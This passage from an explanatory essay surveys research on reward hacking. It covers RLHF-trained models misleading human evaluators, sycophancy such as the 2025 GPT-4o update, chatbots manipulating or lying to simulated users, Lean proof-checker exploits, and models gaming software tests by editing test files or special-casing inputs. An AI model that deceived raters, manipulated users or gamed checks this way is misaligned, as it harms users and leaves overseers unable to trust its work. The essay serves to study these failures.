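Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks. In the traffic task, for instance, the proxy is average speed, and a system that maximizes it makes cars block the on-ramps so that the highway stays clear. The table gives the true reward (higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks):

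| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Each penalty prevented the disasters that occurred without one, a better result for KL than Gao and colleagues or Liu and colleagues found. The new measure did clearly better than KL in the insulin and tomato tasks but barely better for the chatbot. These results somewhat overstate how well every method would work in practice, because the researchers report each method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the weight that way. *SpatialThinker* (2025) found χ² worse than KL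 for training a model to reason about images, though it tested only one weight for each.

The proof requires knowing the correlation, or a safe underestimate of it, in the situations where the system will operate. A correlation measured on the base model's past behavior may not hold in new situations. The proof also guarantees only that the system will do no worse than the base policy. If the base policy is a poor guide to what people would do, as Cohen and colleagues fear, staying close to it gives little assurance.

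## Does human judgment stay reliable when AI is trained to win approval?

Most experiments on over-optimization use a large AI model in place of human raters. Human raters have their own weaknesses, and how much these matter depends on what their verdicts are used for.

A human judgment can be evidence of whether work meets a goal, or it can partly define the goal. A programmer's verdict that a piece of code is correct is evidence of whether the code does what it should, and a programmer who approves broken code is wrong. When someone picks one of three drafts of a wedding toast, their preference is a large part of what makes that draft the right one.

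Training can spoil people's judgments about both facts and what they value. If a model hides a bug, people may be fooled into approving its work, but better testing can expose the error later. Testing may not help if a model gradually changes what its users enjoy, because their approval is sincere and there may be no error to find. Many requests call for both kinds of judgment. For example, people who ask whether they owe a friend an apology partly want facts, such as how the friend will react, and partly want to work out what they care about.

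Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that human raters often answer without holding any opinion, or form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets used for RLHF, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. A preference formed during a conversation is presumably easier to steer than one held for years.

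### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training teaches models to fool people. They trained two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

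Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the passages. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only two or three simple tests each.

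After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
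| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3 percent, but evaluators could easily find only the untrained model's error.

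Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a proxy for approval. Those models did improve at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed reward, rather than training itself, made the wrong answers convincing.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,800 words, and an evaluator reading at a typical speed could finish about a fifth of it in three minutes. The programming reward was also designed to imitate hasty testers. But real raters hurry too, and the work models now do often takes a skilled person hours to check.

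AI judges are open to the same failure. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on math problems, with rewards based only on a weaker model's verdicts. The reward kept rising, but the judge's verdicts matched the true answers less and less, and the trained model's accuracy fell after an early peak. Stronger systems are also generally harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which the overseer's success rate always fell as the other system grew stronger.

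### Flattery

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update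 because users had responded well.

That trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. Trying a model on new users doesn't help if they share the weakness that training exploited. But OpenAI released several changes at once, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided the writer was wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

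Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a non-flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering model were 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work, people rated flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality.

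These people rated the answers after the answers had changed how they saw the conflict. Some of them were probably fooled about whether they had behaved badly, but it's less clear that their ratings were wrong about what kind of conversation they wanted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study in which 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that the AI they chose understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they don't seem to have chosen it for better advice.

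Ratings don't always favor flattery this much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human preferences, using an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries. In many cases the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, so how much ratings favor agreement depends a lot on whom developers ask and how.

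Training can amplify a weak preference into a large effect. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 percent. Given odds like these, a standard reward model would score the more agreeable answer higher by ln(35.5/24.9) ≈ 0.35. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer by about *e*^3.5, or roughly 35. If two answers were equally likely before training and otherwise equally good, the more agreeable one would end up with a probability of about 97 percent and the other with about 3 percent.

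Flattery doesn't seem to be getting steadily worse, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured agreement and flattery across models from different dates and found no substantial upward trend. Developers can evidently counteract raters' preference for flattery once they know to look for it.

### Preferences that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of judges who change. A person's state, θ, covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, so a person can judge the same action good in one state and bad in another. The AI's actions affect which state comes next.

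In their main example, an AI can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob never wants the AI to show him any, even if he later comes to believe in them. If the AI does show him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants more. No policy is best according to both versions of Bob.

A designer therefore has to decide whose judgment counts. Suppose the AI maximizes

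the sum, over all steps *t*, of *R*(action at step *t*, judged by the person's state at step *t*)

Suppose an AI trained to win Bob's approval shows him conspiracy theories. The first scores −100 because Bob dislikes it, but every later one scores +100, so from the third step onward the AI comes out ahead by converting him. In the language of performative prediction, the AI is steering Bob, which improves his ratings. Recommendation systems trained on clicks do roughly the same thing.

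Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each one has a defect:

| Whose judgment the AI tries to satisfy | Defect |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to change people so that they approve more later |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so changing the person can pay even in a single step |
| The person at the start | The AI may lock in early preferences, or pursue a wish that makes the person miserable |
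| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may have to do almost nothing |
| The person at each moment, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, still pays, and the AI is less capable |
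| One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version, and satisfying it may still change the person |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must prefer the AI's behavior to inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

An AI judged by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing the person's mind later, but it will also keep serving those preferences when they are bad for the person. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will make him a poet and keep him writing, even though he hates the life once he has it.

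Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles the second row of the table, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Cheng's participants also rated the flattering model after reading its answers.

The numbers in Bob's example don't determine which version of him is right. If we replace the conspiracy theories with exercise that he dislikes until he gets used to it, the mathematics stays the same but the influence seems good. The two cases differ partly in how the change comes about, and none of the eight objectives directly accounts for whether the AI used true information or lies. It would therefore be premature to conclude that any influence is acceptable once people's preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. Some researchers are looking for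 training methods that remove the incentive to influence people.

### Training on users when a few are susceptible

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users. In each round, the researchers collected new ratings of the chatbot's latest version and trained it on them.

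The chatbot began with ordinary safety training and mostly behaved well. Within a few rounds it learned to fool users by telling them their travel bookings had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. Another behavior it learned was closer to changing the users who judged it. It played down the risks of harmful things they were considering, such as taking up smoking, because the simulated users enjoyed themselves and gave better ratings afterward.

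In a further experiment, only 2 percent of users would reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging harmful behavior. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Averages hide this kind of failure because it affects so few users. Someone who read 100 conversations at random would have a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

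Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75 percent of the data, though it improved the chatbot's results on the public tests. Having another model filter out problematic conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them.

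The experiment used only simulated users, who were more easily swayed than most people would be. It shows what training would do if such users exist, and the 2 percent result makes that a fairly safe assumption. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

### Are the judges already changing?

The spread of words such as "delve", which spoiled the wordfreq database, is one sign that AI affects its judges. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, words ChatGPT overuses became abruptly more common after its release. An analysis that estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT attributes the rise to the model. In writing, much of the change comes from people using the tool. At least 13.5 percent of 2024 biomedical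 abstracts in PubMed were probably processed with a language model.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a weaker effect in unscripted speech. People had moved toward AI's word choices moderately and selectively, and use of "delve" hadn't risen significantly. Some of these words were already becoming more common, according to the study, so models may have only amplified the trend. The review links the models' overuse of such words to RLHF. If that's right, raters' tastes shaped the models' vocabulary, which is now shaping the vocabulary of the population that raters come from. The same loop could also spread preferences that matter more than word choice.

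The evidence on opinions is more direct but covers shorter periods. Cheng's participants changed their view of their own conduct after a single conversation. In another experiment, telling people that advice came from an AI instead of a person did not significantly change its effect. These studies measured people's views soon after they read the advice, so they don't show whether the change lasts.

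Some "human" labels no longer come from people. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two websites where researchers recruit paid participants. Its checks flagged AI use by 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance can't explain a gap that large. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions. Measures such as blocking copy and paste reduce AI use but don't end it.

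Whether it matters that a rater secretly asks a chatbot depends on what the labels are for. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that AI models agreed with a study's own human coders more than crowd workers did, so a rater who uses a chatbot may give a better answer about what a text says. But the chatbot's answer isn't evidence of what the rater prefers, and if developers train a related model on it, the standard loses much of its independence from that model.

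### Critics and debate

If people can't spot errors alone, another AI system could point them out. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is looking for flaws.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 507 people. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Advice from a single AI, which argued for one of the statements, changed accuracy from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due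 to chance.

The improvement is real, but guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. Groups whose members voted after a debate did better, reaching 65.3 percent accuracy when the votes were weighted. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79 percent.

No one had trained these debaters to win. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) suggests what debaters might learn from such training. The researchers wrote debates about detective stories and gave one side a rhetorical advantage, such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacious arguments. Among 369 human judges, this shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates in which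 the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary trick would probably have a smaller effect, but training similarly favors tricks that sway the judge.

Kenton and colleagues did train debaters, adding a critic to the math experiment in which the model had learned to exploit its weaker judge. The critic earned more when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the true answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Debate also largely prevented the later decline. This matters more when developers don't have the true answers and can't tell when to stop training.

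In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. The judge was also an AI model that never changed, so the experiment doesn't show that human judges would stay as reliable.

Simpler kinds of help can work too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant made people better at checking facts, but people relied on it too much when it showed them its verdict and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence worked better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant helped people check court filings against seven legal requirements. For six of the seven, people with the assistant found at least as large a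 share of what they were looking for as people without it, and they still noticed most of the assistant's mistakes.

All of these methods are meant to keep judges from being fooled. They offer little protection against changes in what judges want, and a persuasive debate about what someone ought to want could itself cause such a change.

### Better raters and fresh labels

Paying for expertise should reduce careless errors. The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk suggests that the recruiting platform can matter a lot, and OpenAI's expert testers noticed something its users missed. But Wen's evaluators were experienced and earned up to twice as much for a correct verdict on a passage, and training the AI still made them easier to fool.

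Some disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text, which even careful raters can't remove. *Observational Equivalence* measured disagreement among crowd workers using Gini impurity, the chance that two labels drawn at random (with replacement) from a set differ. It was 10 percentage points higher for texts on which the study's own coders had disagreed than for texts on which they were unanimous. For questions about what people want, hiring experts also changes whose preferences count. A doctor can judge better than a crowd worker whether medical advice is correct, but has no special authority on how blunt a patient would like it to be.

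Another proposal is to collect new labels in every round of training, so that the reward model keeps up with the kinds of answers the latest model gives. This helps when the reward model makes errors that the raters would not, but not when the raters are fooled too. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings every round, and their chatbot still learned to lie about bookings, because users who couldn't see that a booking had failed gave good ratings each time.

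Fresh labels may even make matters worse when the judges' preferences have changed. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, his new labels only confirm that he wants more conspiracy theories. A developer could instead ask people who have never used the system, as Cheng and colleagues in effect did when they compared the models with a Reddit forum. These independent judges provide decent evidence of who behaved badly in a quarrel, but much weaker evidence of what kind of help the person in the quarrel wanted.

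## Do proof checkers and software tests hold up better than judgment?

A program that checks proofs follows rules that training doesn't change, and an eloquent argument can't make it accept a false step. Developers use such programs, along with tests that run a model's code, to provide rewards when they train models on mathematics and programming. Proof checkers faced an unusually hard test in the second half of 2026, when AI companies ran very large searches against them.

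### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A proof in an ordinary paper skips steps that readers can fill in, but a Lean proof must include every step, no matter how trivial, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains. A program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems.

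Suppose the claim is that if *a* < *b*, then *a* < *b* + 1. A proof can combine two known theorems. The first is that *b* < *b* + 1, and the second is that if *x* < *y* and *y* < *z*, then *x* < *z*. The kernel checks that substituting *a*, *b* and *b* + 1 for *x*, *y* and *z* gives exactly the claim. If any piece doesn't fit, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

A person, a search program or a language model can produce the steps of a Lean proof. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, anyone relying on the proof has to trust only the implementation of the kernel that checked it.

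### Proofs found by heavy search

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two similar-looking quantities. For a square of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*,

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a larger square, the determinant and the permanent both add up one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A 20-by-20 square has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids calculating them all and needs a number of operations that grows only as a polynomial in the size *n*. The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut using additions and multiplications. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026)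 explains, Anthropic's version proves that the number of operations for the permanent must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any polynomial.

Both proofs come with versions written for Lean, a proof checker. The Chinese news article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines and OpenAI's about 440,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Lean certifies the proofs to a level "considerably beyond what we'd normally demand" of a journal article.

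A checker that accepts a true theorem might still accept a false one. How well it withstands search depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, and *w* the chance that it is wrong but gets past the checker. Then

share of accepted answers that are correct = *p*/(*p* + *w*)

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct. If a hurried human judge accepts a wrong answer on one attempt in 100, only one accepted answer in 11 is correct. If a checker accepts a wrong answer on one attempt in a billion, only about one accepted answer in a million is wrong. Making more attempts of the same kind doesn't change these proportions. But if the claim is false, or too hard for the model, no attempt is correct, so every accepted answer is wrong, however good the checker is.

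The searches of 2026 suggest that *w* is very small for Lean. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. In October OpenAI released 722 papers solving 372 open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) says the solved problems were under 10 percent of those OpenAI had given its AI. If the AI had had an easy way to fool Lean, it could have appeared to solve the rest too. This evidence is indirect, because fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code and OpenAI may have filtered out suspicious results.

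Mechanical checking also works on proofs too long for anyone to read. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. The people who maintain Lean's main mathematics library certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They did more than run it through the kernel, because a proof can pass the kernel and still not prove what people think it does.

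### Proving the wrong statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives an example. Someone writes in Lean that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. The statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept a very short proof that it is false. A model rewarded for either proving or disproving the statement could earn the reward with that proof, even though Fermat's Last Theorem is true and the kernel has no fault.

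Something similar happened with a real problem in November 2025, when an AI system called Aristotle took a few hours to prove, in Lean, a statement listed as an open problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had left out a key condition in some versions of the problem, and without it the answer followed from a known result. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that nobody had spotted this before the AI's proof. This is an example of selection, because a search through many open problems will tend to solve the ones whose statements are accidentally easy.

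Sometimes the formal theorem is sound but isn't the one people care about. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it does.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because experts had already vetted a statement of it in Lean's library, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Statements that need new definitions are harder to check. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. In the Lean version by the company Axiom, the statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's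 system managed to prove it. The proof is evidence against some mistakes, such as leaving a group off the list, which would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But it could still succeed if the definition of "simple group" were accidentally too narrow, because that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof it accompanies is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but at *x* = 0 that product is −1 and the expression is 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors instead and produced a valid proof of the same theorem. The researchers also found steps in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes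 paper that are stronger than the Lean versions, though they don't claim that the written proof is mistaken.

### Added axioms and bugs in the checker

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one. Most Lean mathematics uses only three standard axioms. Reservoir's *p-neq-np-lean* page presents a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. According to the page, the proof adds two axioms, described as classical results. Lean can therefore confirm only that the conclusion holds if those two axioms are true exactly as written. There is also a project with a claimed Lean-verified proof of the opposite, that P = NP. Neither has settled the question, which Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still listed as open on December 3.

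An extra axiom can also enter less visibly. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean accepting an absurdly short proof. It relied on a function for cutting a piece out of a text. For a piece at an impossibly distant position, Lean's definition of the function gave an empty text, but the compiled version gave the whole text. These two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction. To use the compiled result, the proof needed a shortcut that Lean records as an extra axiom, so listing the proof's axioms exposes the trick. Alpöge's proof ran on one of the affected versions of Lean, but Sutherland, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), found that it used only the three standard axioms, which rules this trick out.

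Bugs in the kernel are more serious, because a list of axioms doesn't reveal them. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.) The disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug there. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes an account from Lean's developers, who fixed the kernel an hour after receiving a report. Kumar thought the overlap between the two bugs was accidental but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

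This is the best evidence that strong search can get past a proof checker, and it comes from a problem that may have no valid disproof. A second checker helps, but two checkers can share a flaw. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

A proof file can also contain programs that run while Lean is checking it, and these can influence the check. Lean (2026) describes another July bug, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel. A tool called comparator blocks most such attacks, though it would not have stopped the Collatz exploit. According to ecosyste.ms, it builds the trusted statement and the submitted proof in restricted environments, confirms that both contain the same statement, checks the axioms and then replays the proof in the kernel.

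Even so, a checker is much easier to correct than a human judge. Once someone fixes a bug, anyone can run the new version on every old proof. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had no comparable way to learn which of their past verdicts were wrong because a persuasive model had misled them.

### Tests see only part of a program's behavior

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It does not directly check how the program handles other inputs. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a million pairs a second would take more than 580,000 years. Programmers therefore test a few cases and assume that the code treats similar cases alike.

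That assumption is reasonable for a person trying to write an addition program, but it fails for a search that keeps any program that passes the tests. If the tests check only 2 + 2, 3 + 5 and 10 + 7, a program containing just those three answers gets full marks. This means *w* in the earlier formula can be large.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) sets *p* to zero to measure how often models take advantage of this. It changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. In one version, a test requires a slightly wrong answer. In another, two tests require different answers for the same input. No program that follows the description can pass, so every pass is gaming.

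The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, which contains short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source projects. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks when one test was wrong. When tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54 percent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 percent. More capable models generally gamed the tests more often. Some models edited the test files, and others wrote special cases for the tested inputs or redefined equality so that any comparison with the expected answer would succeed.

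Hiding the tests nearly eliminated this gaming, though models also solved fewer ordinary tasks without them. Strict instructions to follow the description and report faulty tests cut GPT-5's rate from over 80 percent to about 1 percent on the contradictory puzzles, but it still gamed more than half of the SWE-bench tasks under such instructions. Giving models an explicit way to stop and ask for human help worked better on those tasks, lowering the rate from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3. This fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of effort, in which people game a measure when no honest activity is rewarded as well, since an acceptable way to report failure gives the AI an honest option.

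These percentages overstate how often the same models would game ordinary tests, which honest work can usually pass. METR's observations from June 2025 are closer to normal use. In its RE-Bench tasks, which involve improving machine learning code, o3 gamed the score in 39 of 128 runs, or 30 percent. In a larger set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7 percent. METR suggested that the gap arose partly because models could see the scoring code in RE-Bench.

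One RE-Bench task asked for a faster program. In one run, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. When METR asked o3 ten times whether behavior like this matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time, so more knowledge of what users want would not have solved the problem.

Software tests can mislead even when a model doesn't game them, because maintainers want more from code than the tests cover. In August 2025 METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' own tests in 38 percent of attempts at 18 open-source tasks, but that none of the passing code it reviewed was ready to use as it stood. Common defects were missing documentation and too few new tests. In March 2026 METR had maintainers review code that had passed SWE-bench's tests, written by models from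 mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

### What would a complete specification contain?

One remedy is to replace tests with a proof that the program always does what it should. The proof requires a specification, a formal description of correct behavior, which then becomes the standard that search can exploit.

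Sorting a list of numbers is a simple case. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Adding the requirement that the output contain exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times, rules out every wrong output, however long a model searches for one. The specification still doesn't cover running time or memory use, so a model could meet it with code too slow to be useful.

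Such omissions matter in real software. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a program for handling ZIP files that its developers had proved correct in Lean. Automated testing still found two bugs. One was in a part of the program that the proof didn't cover, where the code used a file's stated size without checking it. The other was in the Lean software that runs compiled programs, and a crafted 156-byte file could trigger it.

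An incomplete specification usually leaves room for gaming, as expected from Skalse and colleagues' theorem that almost any two different rewards disagree somewhere. A complete specification removes that room, but someone has to get every condition right in advance. This is realistic for sorting, arithmetic and many mathematical theorems, where the goal is nearly identical to the formal statement. It is harder for security, because the specification has to cover attacks nobody has thought of.

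Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for many other goals, such as good tutoring, sound advice about a quarrel, or code that other programmers can easily maintain. Mathematics has such goals too. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found that most of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read, even for experts. Lean does not check for clarity, and there is no formal definition of a proof that helps people understand why a theorem is true.

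## Does hiding or replacing the standard keep it valid?

When nobody can write a complete specification, people can still try to protect an imperfect test by keeping its questions secret or writing new ones. Schools did both long before AI developers did, and education researchers found a way to check whether these methods worked.

### The Texas audit

In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the results also affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) checked this rise against the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which students in a sample of Texas schools also took. Nothing depended on the national results, so schools had little reason to prepare for that test.

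Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores on the national test rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of color. On the state test, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. A gain of 0.15 would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 56th, and a gain of 0.49 would move them to the 69th. The gap between white and black students widened slightly on the national test but shrank on the state test, where by 1998 it was about half as large as on the national one.

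Texas wrote new questions every year, so students couldn't have memorized the answers. But the new questions closely resembled the old ones, which the state published after each test. Klein and colleagues had no direct proof, but they suggest that schools spent a lot of class time drilling students on those types of questions. If so, replacing the questions prevented memorization, but schools could still coach students on whatever the old and new questions had in common.

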